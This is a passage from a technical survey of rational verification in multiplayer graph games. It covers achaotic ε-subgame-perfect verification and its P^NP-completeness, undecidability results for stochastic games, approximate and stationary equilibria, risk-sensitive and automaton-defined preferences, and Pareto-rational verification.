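Brice and colleagues propose a different test for games without equilibria, called achaotic rational verification. It extends an idea that Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin had used for a single opponent, which is to consider responses as close to best as possible when no best response exists.

A strategy profile is an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every history, no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a mean-payoff game, every profile qualifies if ε is at least the largest difference between any two rewards of the same player, so ε-subgame-perfect equilibria always exist for large enough ε.

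For a single program, let ε_min be the smallest ε for which the program has an ε-subgame-perfect response. Achaotic verification is the problem of deciding whether Leader gets more than t in every ε_min-subgame-perfect response. If the program has an exact subgame-perfect response, then ε_min = 0 and this is the ordinary verification problem.

In the four-vertex game, ε_min = 1. Every profitable deviation in the three-step proof gains at least 1, so the proof also rules out ε-equilibria for every ε below 1. If both players always leave, Player 1 gets 1 and could gain exactly 1 more by passing, while Player 2 gets 2 and would get only 1 by passing. This profile is therefore a 1-subgame-perfect equilibrium, and achaotic verification compares t with Leader's payoff of 0. The program passes only if t is below 0, as it should.

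### One tolerance or several

The published definitions differ for protocols, which allow Leader several strategies. In the 2023 paper, the same ε applies to all these strategies, so it is enough that one of them has an ε-response. In Brice's thesis, each strategy has its own ε.

Suppose Leader moves first, either to a vertex x, where the token stays forever and Leader gets 2, or into the four-vertex game, where Leader gets 0. Let t = 1. The strategy that moves to x has an exact response, so ε can be 0 under the paper's definition. The strategy that enters the four-vertex game has no exact response, so it passes automatically and the protocol passes too, which is the temptation of chaos again. Under the thesis's definition, ε = 1 for the strategy that enters the four-vertex game, and the protocol fails.

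However, the thesis's definition does not always match the product game. Suppose we insert a vertex between a and b where Leader may either let the token through or send it to a dead end that pays both players 0. Suppose also that Leader gets 0 if the players pass forever and 1 otherwise, and that t = 0. In the product game, Demon can always choose the dead end. Player 1 then leaves at once, which gives an exact equilibrium, so ε_min = 0. Passing forever is not an exact equilibrium outcome, because player 1 could leave, so the protocol passes verification. The thesis's definition also requires testing the strategy that always lets the token through. For this strategy ε_min = 1, and passing forever becomes an acceptable response that gives Leader 0, so the protocol fails verification.

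Brice states that the earlier translation between verification and the universal threshold problem also applies to the achaotic versions. This holds for single programs if one checks responses only after histories the program can produce. For protocols, the complexity result that follows concerns the least ε of the product game.

### The least ε has a short description

Brice and colleagues prove that the universal form of the problem is P^NP-complete. In this form, the input is a mean-payoff game, a player i and a threshold t, and the task is to decide whether every ε_min-subgame-perfect equilibrium gives player i more than t. P^NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. It contains NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE.

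For a given ε, deciding whether some ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium has payoffs in given intervals is in NP. The short proofs from the exact case still work, except that the negotiation function may now raise each demand by up to ε. A requirement whose demands all rise by at most ε is called an ε-fixed point. In the four-vertex game, demands of 0 at a and 1 at b form a 1-fixed point, because every play meets them and the negotiation function therefore raises them to the punishment values 1 and 2.

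An algorithm can search for ε_min only if a smallest ε exists. In Brice's example of the waiting player, it does not, because ε-responses exist for every ε > 0 but not for ε = 0. Brice and colleagues show that mean-payoff games cannot behave in this way. As ε decreases towards the infimum of the values that allow equilibria, the least ε-fixed points rise. They stay bounded at the initial vertex, because some play must still meet the demand there. The negotiation function is continuous from below, which means that its value at the limit of a rising sequence of requirements is the limit of its values. The limiting requirement is therefore a fixed point for the infimum itself, and equilibria exist there too. (The published proofs print −δ where the definition of a δ-fixed point needs +δ.)

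The number ε_min also has only polynomially many digits. The smallest ε for which a requirement λ is an ε-fixed point is the largest increase nego(λ)(v) − λ(v) over all vertices v. Minimising this increase over all requirements gives ε_min, so ε_min is the minimum of a piecewise linear function over finitely many polyhedra. This minimum lies at a corner, and the corners have short coordinates for the same reason as in the exact case.

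### Binary search with an NP oracle

Let R be the largest absolute value of any reward. Since ε_min lies between 0 and 2R, an algorithm can find it by binary search. At each step it sets ε to the midpoint of the remaining interval and queries the oracle on whether the game has an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the four-vertex game R = 3, so the search starts between 0 and 6. The answers are yes for 3, yes for 1.5, no for 0.75 and yes for 1.125, and the interval narrows toward 1.

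If the numerator and denominator of ε_min each have at most p binary digits, then any two distinct candidates differ by at least 1/2²ᵖ. After polynomially many oracle queries, the interval contains only one candidate, which the algorithm can recover with continued fractions. One last query decides whether some ε_min-subgame-perfect equilibrium gives player i at most t. If so, the answer to the universal problem is no.

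### Writing an assignment into ε

To prove hardness, Brice and colleagues start from a known P^NP-complete problem. Given a Boolean formula with variables x₁, …, xₙ in a fixed order, is xₙ true in its lexicographically first satisfying assignment? Writing 1 for true and 0 for false turns each assignment into the binary fraction

N = x₁/2 + x₂/4 + … + xₙ/2ⁿ,

and the lexicographically first satisfying assignment is the one with the smallest N.

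The game extends the four-vertex game. Alice and Bob pass the token between a and b with rewards 0 and 3, and Bob can leave for a payoff of 2 each. Instead of leaving for c, Alice can enter a part of the graph where the token goes round and round through the formula. In each round a player called Solver picks xᵢ or ¬xᵢ for every variable, and the token then visits a vertex for every clause. Each literal and each clause has its own player, who can send the token to a sink whenever it visits their vertex. If Solver makes the same choices in every round, the payoffs are:

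- The player for a literal gets 4 if Solver picks it and 0 otherwise. The sink pays 4.
- The player for a clause gets 2 for each literal of the clause that Solver picks. The sink pays 2.
- Alice gets 2 − N. The sink pays 1.
- Bob gets 0, in the sink as well.
- A player called Witness gets 0 if Solver picks xₙ, and more than 0 if Solver picks ¬xₙ or the token ends anywhere else.

Suppose Solver follows a satisfying assignment. The players for the chosen literals and for the clauses then get at least what they would get at the sink. Alice plans to enter at every visit to a, so Bob leaves at b, because he would otherwise get 0. Alice gets 2 − N by entering and would get 2 by passing, so she would gain N by deviating. No other player has a profitable deviation, so the profile is an N-subgame-perfect equilibrium but not an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium for any ε < N.

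Conversely, suppose some profile is an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium with ε < 1. As in the four-vertex game, Alice must keep planning to enter. If she stopped, either Bob would leave although passing forever would give him 3, or they would pass forever and Alice would get 0 instead of at least 1. Bob therefore leaves again and again, so Alice can always get 2 by passing until he does. This means that whenever she plans to enter, she must expect more than 1, so the token never reaches the sink.

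The payoffs of the players for xᵢ and ¬xᵢ add up to at most 4, and each must get at least 3 if the token visits its vertex, so Solver never picks both. Each clause's player must get at least 1, so Solver picks a literal in every clause. Solver's choices therefore form a satisfying assignment. Alice's gain from passing is the N of that assignment, and this gain is at most ε. Therefore, ε_min is the N of the lexicographically first satisfying assignment.

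For the formula x₁ ∨ x₂, the possible assignments are:

| x₁ | x₂ | Satisfies the formula? | Alice's payoff from entering | Her gain from passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | no; the clause's player goes to the sink | 1 | 1 |
| false | true | yes | 7/4 | 1/4 |
| true | false | yes | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| true | true | yes | 5/4 | 3/4 |

The least ε is 1/4, so in every 1/4-subgame-perfect equilibrium that enters the formula, Solver makes x₁ false and x₂ true. Witness gets 0 there because the last variable, x₂, is true. If we add the clause ¬x₂, only the third row satisfies the formula. The least ε is then 1/2, and Witness always gets more than 0.

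If the formula is unsatisfiable, ε_min = 1. Even with this tolerance, an equilibrium that stayed among the clauses forever would yield a satisfying assignment, which is impossible, so Witness again gets more than 0. In every case, some ε_min-subgame-perfect equilibrium gives Witness 0 exactly when xₙ is true in the first satisfying assignment.

Ordinary subgame-perfect verification of mean-payoff games is coNP-complete. Achaotic verification is therefore harder unless NP and coNP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

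### How much near-rationality guarantees

Unlike ordinary verification, achaotic verification never accepts a program just because there are no responses to check. It gives the same results as ordinary verification in games that have exact equilibria. The game determines the tolerance, so the analyst does not have to choose one.

But the tolerance the game determines may be too large to rule out much. In the four-vertex game, every strategy profile is a 1-subgame-perfect equilibrium, because no player can ever gain more than 1 by deviating. A player who passes forever for 0 can gain only 1 by leaving, a player who gets 1 can reach at most 2, and player 2 can improve on 2 only by getting 3. Every response therefore counts as "as rational as possible", and achaotic verification is the same as verification against a hostile environment.

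Achaotic subgame-perfect verification can therefore be stricter than Nash verification, whereas ordinary subgame-perfect verification never is. Suppose Leader gets 0 if the players pass forever and 1 otherwise. Every Nash equilibrium gives Leader 1, because player 1 would deviate rather than pass forever. But achaotic subgame-perfect verification rejects the program for t = 0, because passing forever is a 1-subgame-perfect outcome.

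A common ε also makes the verdict depend on the units of the rewards, whereas rescaling a player's rewards does not change the exact equilibria. For example, multiplying all of player 1's rewards by 10 does not change player 1's preferences. The least ε is still 1, because player 2 can tolerate a loss of 1, but player 1 would now gain 10 by leaving instead of passing forever. Passing forever is therefore no longer a 1-subgame-perfect outcome, and the same program now meets the threshold t = 0.

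The tolerance also applies to the whole game, so one unstable part loosens the equilibrium condition everywhere else. Suppose a third player first chooses between the four-vertex game, for a payoff of 0, and a safe region, for a payoff of 5. In the safe region, a fourth player chooses between an option that gives both the fourth player and Leader a payoff of 1, and an option that gives the fourth player 1/2 and Leader 0. With a tolerance of 1, the third player still always chooses the safe region, but the fourth player may give up 1/2, so the program fails for t = 0. If we delete the four-vertex game, which nobody enters, the program passes.

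Actual behaviour may also resemble none of the near-equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium with ε > 0, some players may forgo a gain that they could see and take. An agent that notices the gain may change its plan, and the others then respond. In a game without an exact equilibrium, this process cannot settle. The mismatch does no harm in the four-vertex game, because all behaviour counts there.

An analyst who knows how large a gain from deviating each agent would ignore can set the tolerances in advance. Dividing player j's rewards by that player's tolerance εⱼ gives every player a tolerance of 1 and removes the dependence on units. For a fixed tolerance, the universal problem is in coNP. One extra NP query checks whether any response meets the tolerance, since otherwise a program could pass merely because no response does.

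## Randomness, general preferences and other kinds of rational response

The games so far exclude chance, and their players use only pure strategies, which never randomise. Chance can enter a game in two ways. Some vertices may belong to no player and have fixed probabilities for the next edge, as when a network loses one message in a hundred. The players may also randomise, so that a strategy gives a probability for each edge instead of choosing one. In both cases each player tries to maximise the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

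Randomising can change a verdict even in a very small game. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) gives a three-player example. Player 1 and then player 2 may leave the game, and player 0 gets nothing if either does. If both stay, player 0 gets 1 and chooses between an exit that rewards player 1 and one that rewards player 2. Suppose the reward is 1 and a player who leaves gets 1/2.

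If player 0 plans one exit for certain, the player who would get nothing leaves, so player 0 gets 0 in every pure Nash equilibrium. If player 0 chooses the exit by tossing a fair coin, players 1 and 2 both expect 1/2 by staying, neither gains by leaving, and player 0 gets 1. If we add a player, Witness, who gets 1 when player 0 gets 0, and 0 otherwise, then Witness gets more than 0 in every Nash equilibrium when the players use pure strategies, but not when they may randomise.

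### Counters made of probabilities

In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, Ummels and Wojtczak (2011) study games in which players take turns, chance decides the move at some vertices, and each player wins if play reaches one of certain dead ends. They ask whether some Nash equilibrium makes player 0 win with probability 1. No algorithm can confirm every case where such an equilibrium exists, even if games are limited to ten players. This holds for both pure and randomised strategies.

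The proof simulates a two-counter machine, as the proof for energy games does, but it stores each counter's value as a probability. If the counter holds i, player 0 has to reach a certain vertex with probability c = 2⁻ⁱ. Player 0 can do this without randomising, by using a chance vertex as a fair coin i times and going on only if every toss comes up heads. Adding 1 to the counter halves c, and subtracting 1 doubles it.

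Two watchers, A and B, check each counter. At every step of the simulation, the play ends with probability 1/2 in a test of one of the counters. Over the rest of the play, A's and B's chances of winning add up to 1/2. A can quit the game for a payoff of 1/3 and B for 1/6, and player 0 loses if either quits. In an equilibrium where player 0 wins with probability 1, nobody quits, so A's chance of winning is at least 1/3 and B's is at least 1/6. Since 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, A's chance is exactly 1/3 and B's is exactly 1/6.

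This exactness forces player 0 to update the counters correctly. Suppose the machine adds 1 to a counter, and let c and c′ be the probabilities before and after. The chance that A wins during this step or the next is

1/4 − c/16 + c′/8.

A's overall chance is 1/3 at every step only if this expression always equals 1/4, which means c′ = c/2. If player 0 leaves c at 1 instead of halving it, and all later steps are correct, A's overall chance rises to 19/48 and B's falls to 5/48. B would then prefer to quit and get 1/6. If c′ is too small, A quits.

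Tests for zero work in the same way. An empty counter has c = 1, so subtracting from it would require a probability of 2. The branch for an empty counter sets c′ = 1, and the watchers accept this only if c was already 1. Each counter needs one pair of watchers for even steps and another for odd steps, so the two counters need eight watchers. Player 0 and a player who chooses the machine's transitions bring the total to ten players.

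The equilibrium exists exactly if the machine runs forever, so the existential problem is not RE. For the universal problem, we again add a Witness who wins when player 0 loses. Witness gets more than 0 in every Nash equilibrium exactly if the machine halts, so no procedure can confirm every no-answer. Witness can also be Leader, so rational verification is undecidable here even for a system that does nothing. In energy games, by contrast, a procedure can confirm every no-answer to the Nash problem but not every yes-answer.

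Random vertices are not necessary for this result. In their paper on limit-average games, Ummels and Wojtczak remove them and let player 0 randomise instead. They add players whose incentives force player 0 to choose each option with probability 1/2. If player 0 continues the simulation with probability p, one added player expects 3 − 2p and could quit for 2, while another expects 2p and could quit for 1. Both stay only if p = 1/2. The existential problem is therefore not recursively enumerable for turn-based games with fourteen players, even if all rewards come at dead ends. Without any randomness, the same problem is NP-complete for mean payoffs in general and takes polynomial time when all rewards come at dead ends.

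If the players move simultaneously, a game may have no Nash equilibrium even in randomised strategies. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the set of fourteen-player games with one is not RE either. There is therefore no general way to confirm that such a game has an equilibrium, so a claim about all its equilibria may be vacuously true.

### Strategies without memory

The problem remains undecidable when players are limited to finite memory. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this for fourteen players, using a third counter that increases at every step, so that a finite-memory equilibrium exists only if the machine halts. For pure strategies, searching through all finite-memory profiles at least confirms every yes-answer to the existential problem.

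The problem becomes decidable if strategies are stationary, meaning that the probabilities depend only on the current vertex. A stationary profile is a finite list of numbers, and a formula can describe the equilibrium condition. The formula's variables are the probability of each edge, each player's expected payoff from each vertex, and an upper bound on what that player could get by deviating. The conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities because an expected payoff is a sum of probabilities times payoffs at the next vertices.

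Deciding whether such a formula has a solution in the real numbers takes polynomial memory, so both the existential and the universal problem are in PSPACE. Problems that reduce to such formulas form a class called ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, cite a 2020 proof by Hansen and Sølvsten that the existential problem is ∃ℝ-complete.

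However, stationary players cannot remember who deviated. In another example by Ummels and Wojtczak, players 1 and 2 can each send the token to a vertex where player 0 chooses left or right. Going left punishes player 2 and going right punishes player 1. If player 0 remembers who sent the token, neither player 1 nor player 2 gains by sending it, and player 0 wins. A stationary player 0 must treat both the same way, so one of them always gains by sending it, and player 0 gets 0 in every stationary equilibrium. A verifier who considers only stationary responses may therefore accept a system that fails against agents who remember one fact.

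Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) object in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that a robot without memory must act the same way every time it returns to a location. One can add the missing memory to the graph, but this makes the graph much larger.

### Approximate equilibria

The simulation of a two-counter machine depends on exact equalities, so tolerating small errors might also restore decidability. The approximate problem takes as input a game, a payoff interval for each player and a number ε > 0. An algorithm must answer yes if some exact Nash equilibrium has payoffs in the intervals. It must answer no if no ε-Nash equilibrium has payoffs within ε of the intervals. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

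Asadi and colleagues solve this problem for stationary strategies in turn-based games. An exact equilibrium may need probabilities that are irrational or extremely small. In one five-player example, the only suitable equilibria use probabilities of about 1/2^(2ⁿ), where n grows with the size of the game. Such a number takes 2ⁿ digits as an ordinary binary fraction, but only about n in floating-point form, which stores the exponent separately.

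Asadi and colleagues show that rounding the probabilities of an exact equilibrium to floating-point numbers gives an ε-equilibrium with a short description. An algorithm can check it by fixing all strategies but one and using an NP oracle to decide whether the remaining player can gain more than ε. The approximate problem is therefore in NP^NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check with an NP oracle. It is also NP-hard.

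Henzinger and Thejaswini allow the players any strategies but consider only stopping games, which reach a dead end with probability 1 whatever the players do. The players may move simultaneously, and moves may have random results. The exact problem remains undecidable, because the ten-player game described above is a stopping game. Henzinger and Thejaswini add that a small change to the proof covers subgame-perfect equilibria.

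Their algorithm for the approximate problem has three steps:

1. Cut off the memory. In a stopping game, the chance that the play is still running falls exponentially over time, so what the players do very late hardly matters. Every Nash equilibrium therefore has an approximation that becomes stationary after a fixed number of steps.
2. Summarise each strategy profile by two numbers per player, the expected payoff and the most that the player could get by deviating. These numbers are enough to tell whether the profile is an ε-equilibrium with suitable payoffs.
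3. Starting from the stationary profiles, find which summaries are possible with one more step of memory, then with two, and so on. There are infinitely many summaries at each stage, so the algorithm covers them with small cubes.

With ten vertices that are not dead ends, transition probabilities of at least 1/2, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the bound on the number of steps with memory is about 45,000. The algorithm takes exponential time, and the problem is PSPACE-hard even if the players take turns and use pure strategies.

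In verification, the algorithm checks whether there is a bad equilibrium. It always answers yes when an exact bad equilibrium exists, so a no proves that the system passes. A yes shows only that some profile is close to being a bad equilibrium, so the algorithm may reject a good system.

An analyst can rerun the algorithm with smaller and smaller values of ε. If the system passes, the algorithm eventually returns "no". Otherwise there would be bad ε-equilibria for every ε > 0, and some sequence of them would converge as ε goes to 0. Late moves hardly affect payoffs in a stopping game, so the limit would be an exact bad equilibrium. The universal problem for stopping games is therefore RE, as it is for discounted sums. For stopping games, we also know that the problem is not co-RE, so it is undecidable.

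These results assume that the analyst knows every transition probability exactly. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, allow each probability to lie in an interval, but they evaluate only the equilibrium with the highest guaranteed total payoff.

### Extreme attitudes to risk

Changing how players compare gambles can also restore decidability. Suppose a player can have 4 for certain or toss a coin for 10 or 0. A player who maximises the expected payoff tosses the coin. So does an extreme optimist, who looks only at the best payoff that has a positive probability. An extreme pessimist looks only at the worst such payoff and takes the 4.

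A Nash equilibrium among optimists and pessimists of this kind is called an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium. *Finding equilibria* (2025) proves that the constrained existence problem for these equilibria is NP-complete in turn-based games with random vertices, whether or not the players may randomise or use memory. The problem is still NP-hard if all players are pessimists, but it is P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time, if all are optimists. The universal threshold problem is therefore in coNP, and in P if all players are optimists.

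The problem is easier because these players care only about which dead ends are possible, not how likely each one is. They treat probabilities of 1/32 and 1/64 the same, so a probability can no longer serve as a counter.

Henzinger and Thejaswini extend the NP-completeness result to stopping games with simultaneous moves. This case is difficult because the players who punish a deviator may each need to randomise but have no common coin with which to coordinate. The extension uses a recent result that such a team can punish without memory or shared randomness.

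Extreme players are a crude model of people. For an extreme pessimist, a road with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal crash is as bad as a road where a fatal crash is certain. A driver who thinks like this has no reason to choose the safer road unless it has no chance of a fatal crash.

### Preferences given by automata

With all the payoffs so far, each player ranks plays by a number, but some preferences do not fit a number well. For example, a delivery robot with two customers may prefer serving both to serving one, without ranking the customers or being willing to trade one for the other.

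*Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* gives each player a finite set of possible outcomes and, for each outcome, a deterministic parity automaton that recognises the plays with that outcome. A list of pairs specifies which outcomes the player prefers to which others. A deviation is profitable if the player prefers its outcome to the current one.

The list may contain any pairs, even ones that don't form a consistent ranking. Suppose a single player chooses between a and b and prefers each to the other. Whichever the player chooses, switching is a profitable deviation, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibria always exist if every player's preferences form a strict partial order, meaning that they contain no cycles and that a player who prefers z to y and y to x also prefers z to x. Even then, there may be no subgame-perfect equilibrium. The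 four-vertex game without one is an example, since each player only has to rank three outcomes: player 1 leaves, player 2 leaves, or they pass forever.

Deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player a given outcome or one they prefer is EXPTIME-complete for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. If the number of outcomes per player is fixed, the Nash problem becomes PSPACE-complete, but the subgame-perfect problem remains EXPTIME-complete even with three outcomes per player. With ordinary parity goals, both problems are only NP-complete. In a parity game the colours are part of the graph, whereas here an algorithm also has to track the states of all the automata, which have exponentially many combinations.

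The algorithm uses another game between Prover and Challenger. Prover announces an outcome for every player and then moves the token along the proposed play. Challenger accepts each move or makes the owner of the vertex deviate. After a deviation, Prover announces new outcomes, and the player who deviated must not prefer the new outcome to any announced since their current series of deviations began. Prover wins in three cases:

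- Challenger eventually stops deviating, and the play has the outcomes announced last.
- Several players deviate infinitely often, because an equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time.
- One player deviates infinitely often and does not reach an outcome that this player prefers to those announced along the way.

For the lower bound, two players, Eve and Adam, simulate a Turing machine that has as many tape cells as its input has symbols. Eve chooses the machine's next step in some states and Adam chooses it in the others, and Eve wants the machine to accept. Eve also announces the contents of the tape, and either player may report an error after each announcement. The preferences penalize a false report as severely as a missed error, so the simulation is correct in equilibrium. Some subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches the accepting vertex if and only if the machine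 accepts. Unlike the counters in an energy game, the tape has a fixed length, so the problem remains decidable.

The universal question can be whether every equilibrium avoids a set of bad plays that an automaton recognises. To answer it, we add a player who owns no vertex and prefers the bad plays, and ask whether some equilibrium gives this player a bad play. The answer is no exactly when every equilibrium avoids the bad plays, so the universal question is also EXPTIME-complete.

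### An environment that acts as one agent

In a Nash equilibrium, the other agents act individually and make no agreements. But they may belong to one organisation, or be parts of a single machine with several goals. Pareto-rational verification, which Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines introduced for yes-or-no goals, covers this case by treating the whole environment as one player with several goals.

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin extend this to goals with costs. Every edge has a non-negative cost for each target, and the cost of a target is the total up to the first visit, or +∞ if the play never reaches it. A response to Leader's strategy is rational if it is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other play the strategy allows lowers one cost without raising another. The program passes if Leader's own cost is at most c in every rational response.

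Nash and Pareto rationality can disagree completely. Suppose Leader has nothing to decide. Player 1 can stop, or hand the token to player 2, who can share or keep:

| Play | Cost for player 1 | Cost for player 2 | Nash outcome? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| player 1 stops | 4 | 4 | yes | no; sharing is better for both |
| player 2 shares | 3 | 3 | no; player 2 would keep | yes |
| player 2 keeps | +∞ | 2 | no; player 1 would stop | yes |

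No play is rational in both the Nash and Pareto senses. If Leader reaches its target only when player 1 stops, the system passes Nash verification and fails Pareto verification. If Leader reaches its target only in the other two plays, the system fails Nash verification and passes Pareto verification. Neither test can therefore safely replace the other, and an analyst has to know whether the agents can make binding agreements.

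Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin give the following results. In the yes-or-no rows, a player cares only about whether the play reaches the target:

| Rational response | Verifying one program | Verifying a protocol | Cooperative synthesis | Non-cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, with costs | Π₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-hard, decidability open |
| Pareto, yes-or-no | Π₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
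| Nash, with costs | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete | EXPTIME-hard, decidability open |
| Nash, yes-or-no | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The two verification columns cover the universal question, and the cooperative synthesis column covers an existential one. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP.

The class Π₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "for every x there is a y", where x and y are short and easy to check. Pareto verification has this form, because a program passes if, for every play that is bad for Leader, there is another play that is better for the environment. These plays can be exponentially long when the costs are large numbers, so a short proof cannot list their vertices. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin describe them briefly with Parikh automata, which count how often a path uses each edge.

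Non-cooperative synthesis with costs is partly solved. For Nash responses, it is NP-complete if the environment has one player and EXPTIME-hard if it has two or more. The corrected version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim of PSPACE-hardness for one player. For Pareto responses, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete if all players have the same costs on every edge. If costs may be negative, both problems are undecidable.

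Brice studies agents who may form groups, a case between never cooperating and always cooperating. He uses strong secure equilibria, in which no group of players can make an outsider worse off without also making one of its own members worse off, and proposes them as a model of safe protocols among agents who do not trust each other. The constrained existence problem is PSPACE-complete for parity games and EXPTIME-complete if separate parity automata define the goals. Deciding whether every strong secure equilibrium meets a threshold is in the same classes.
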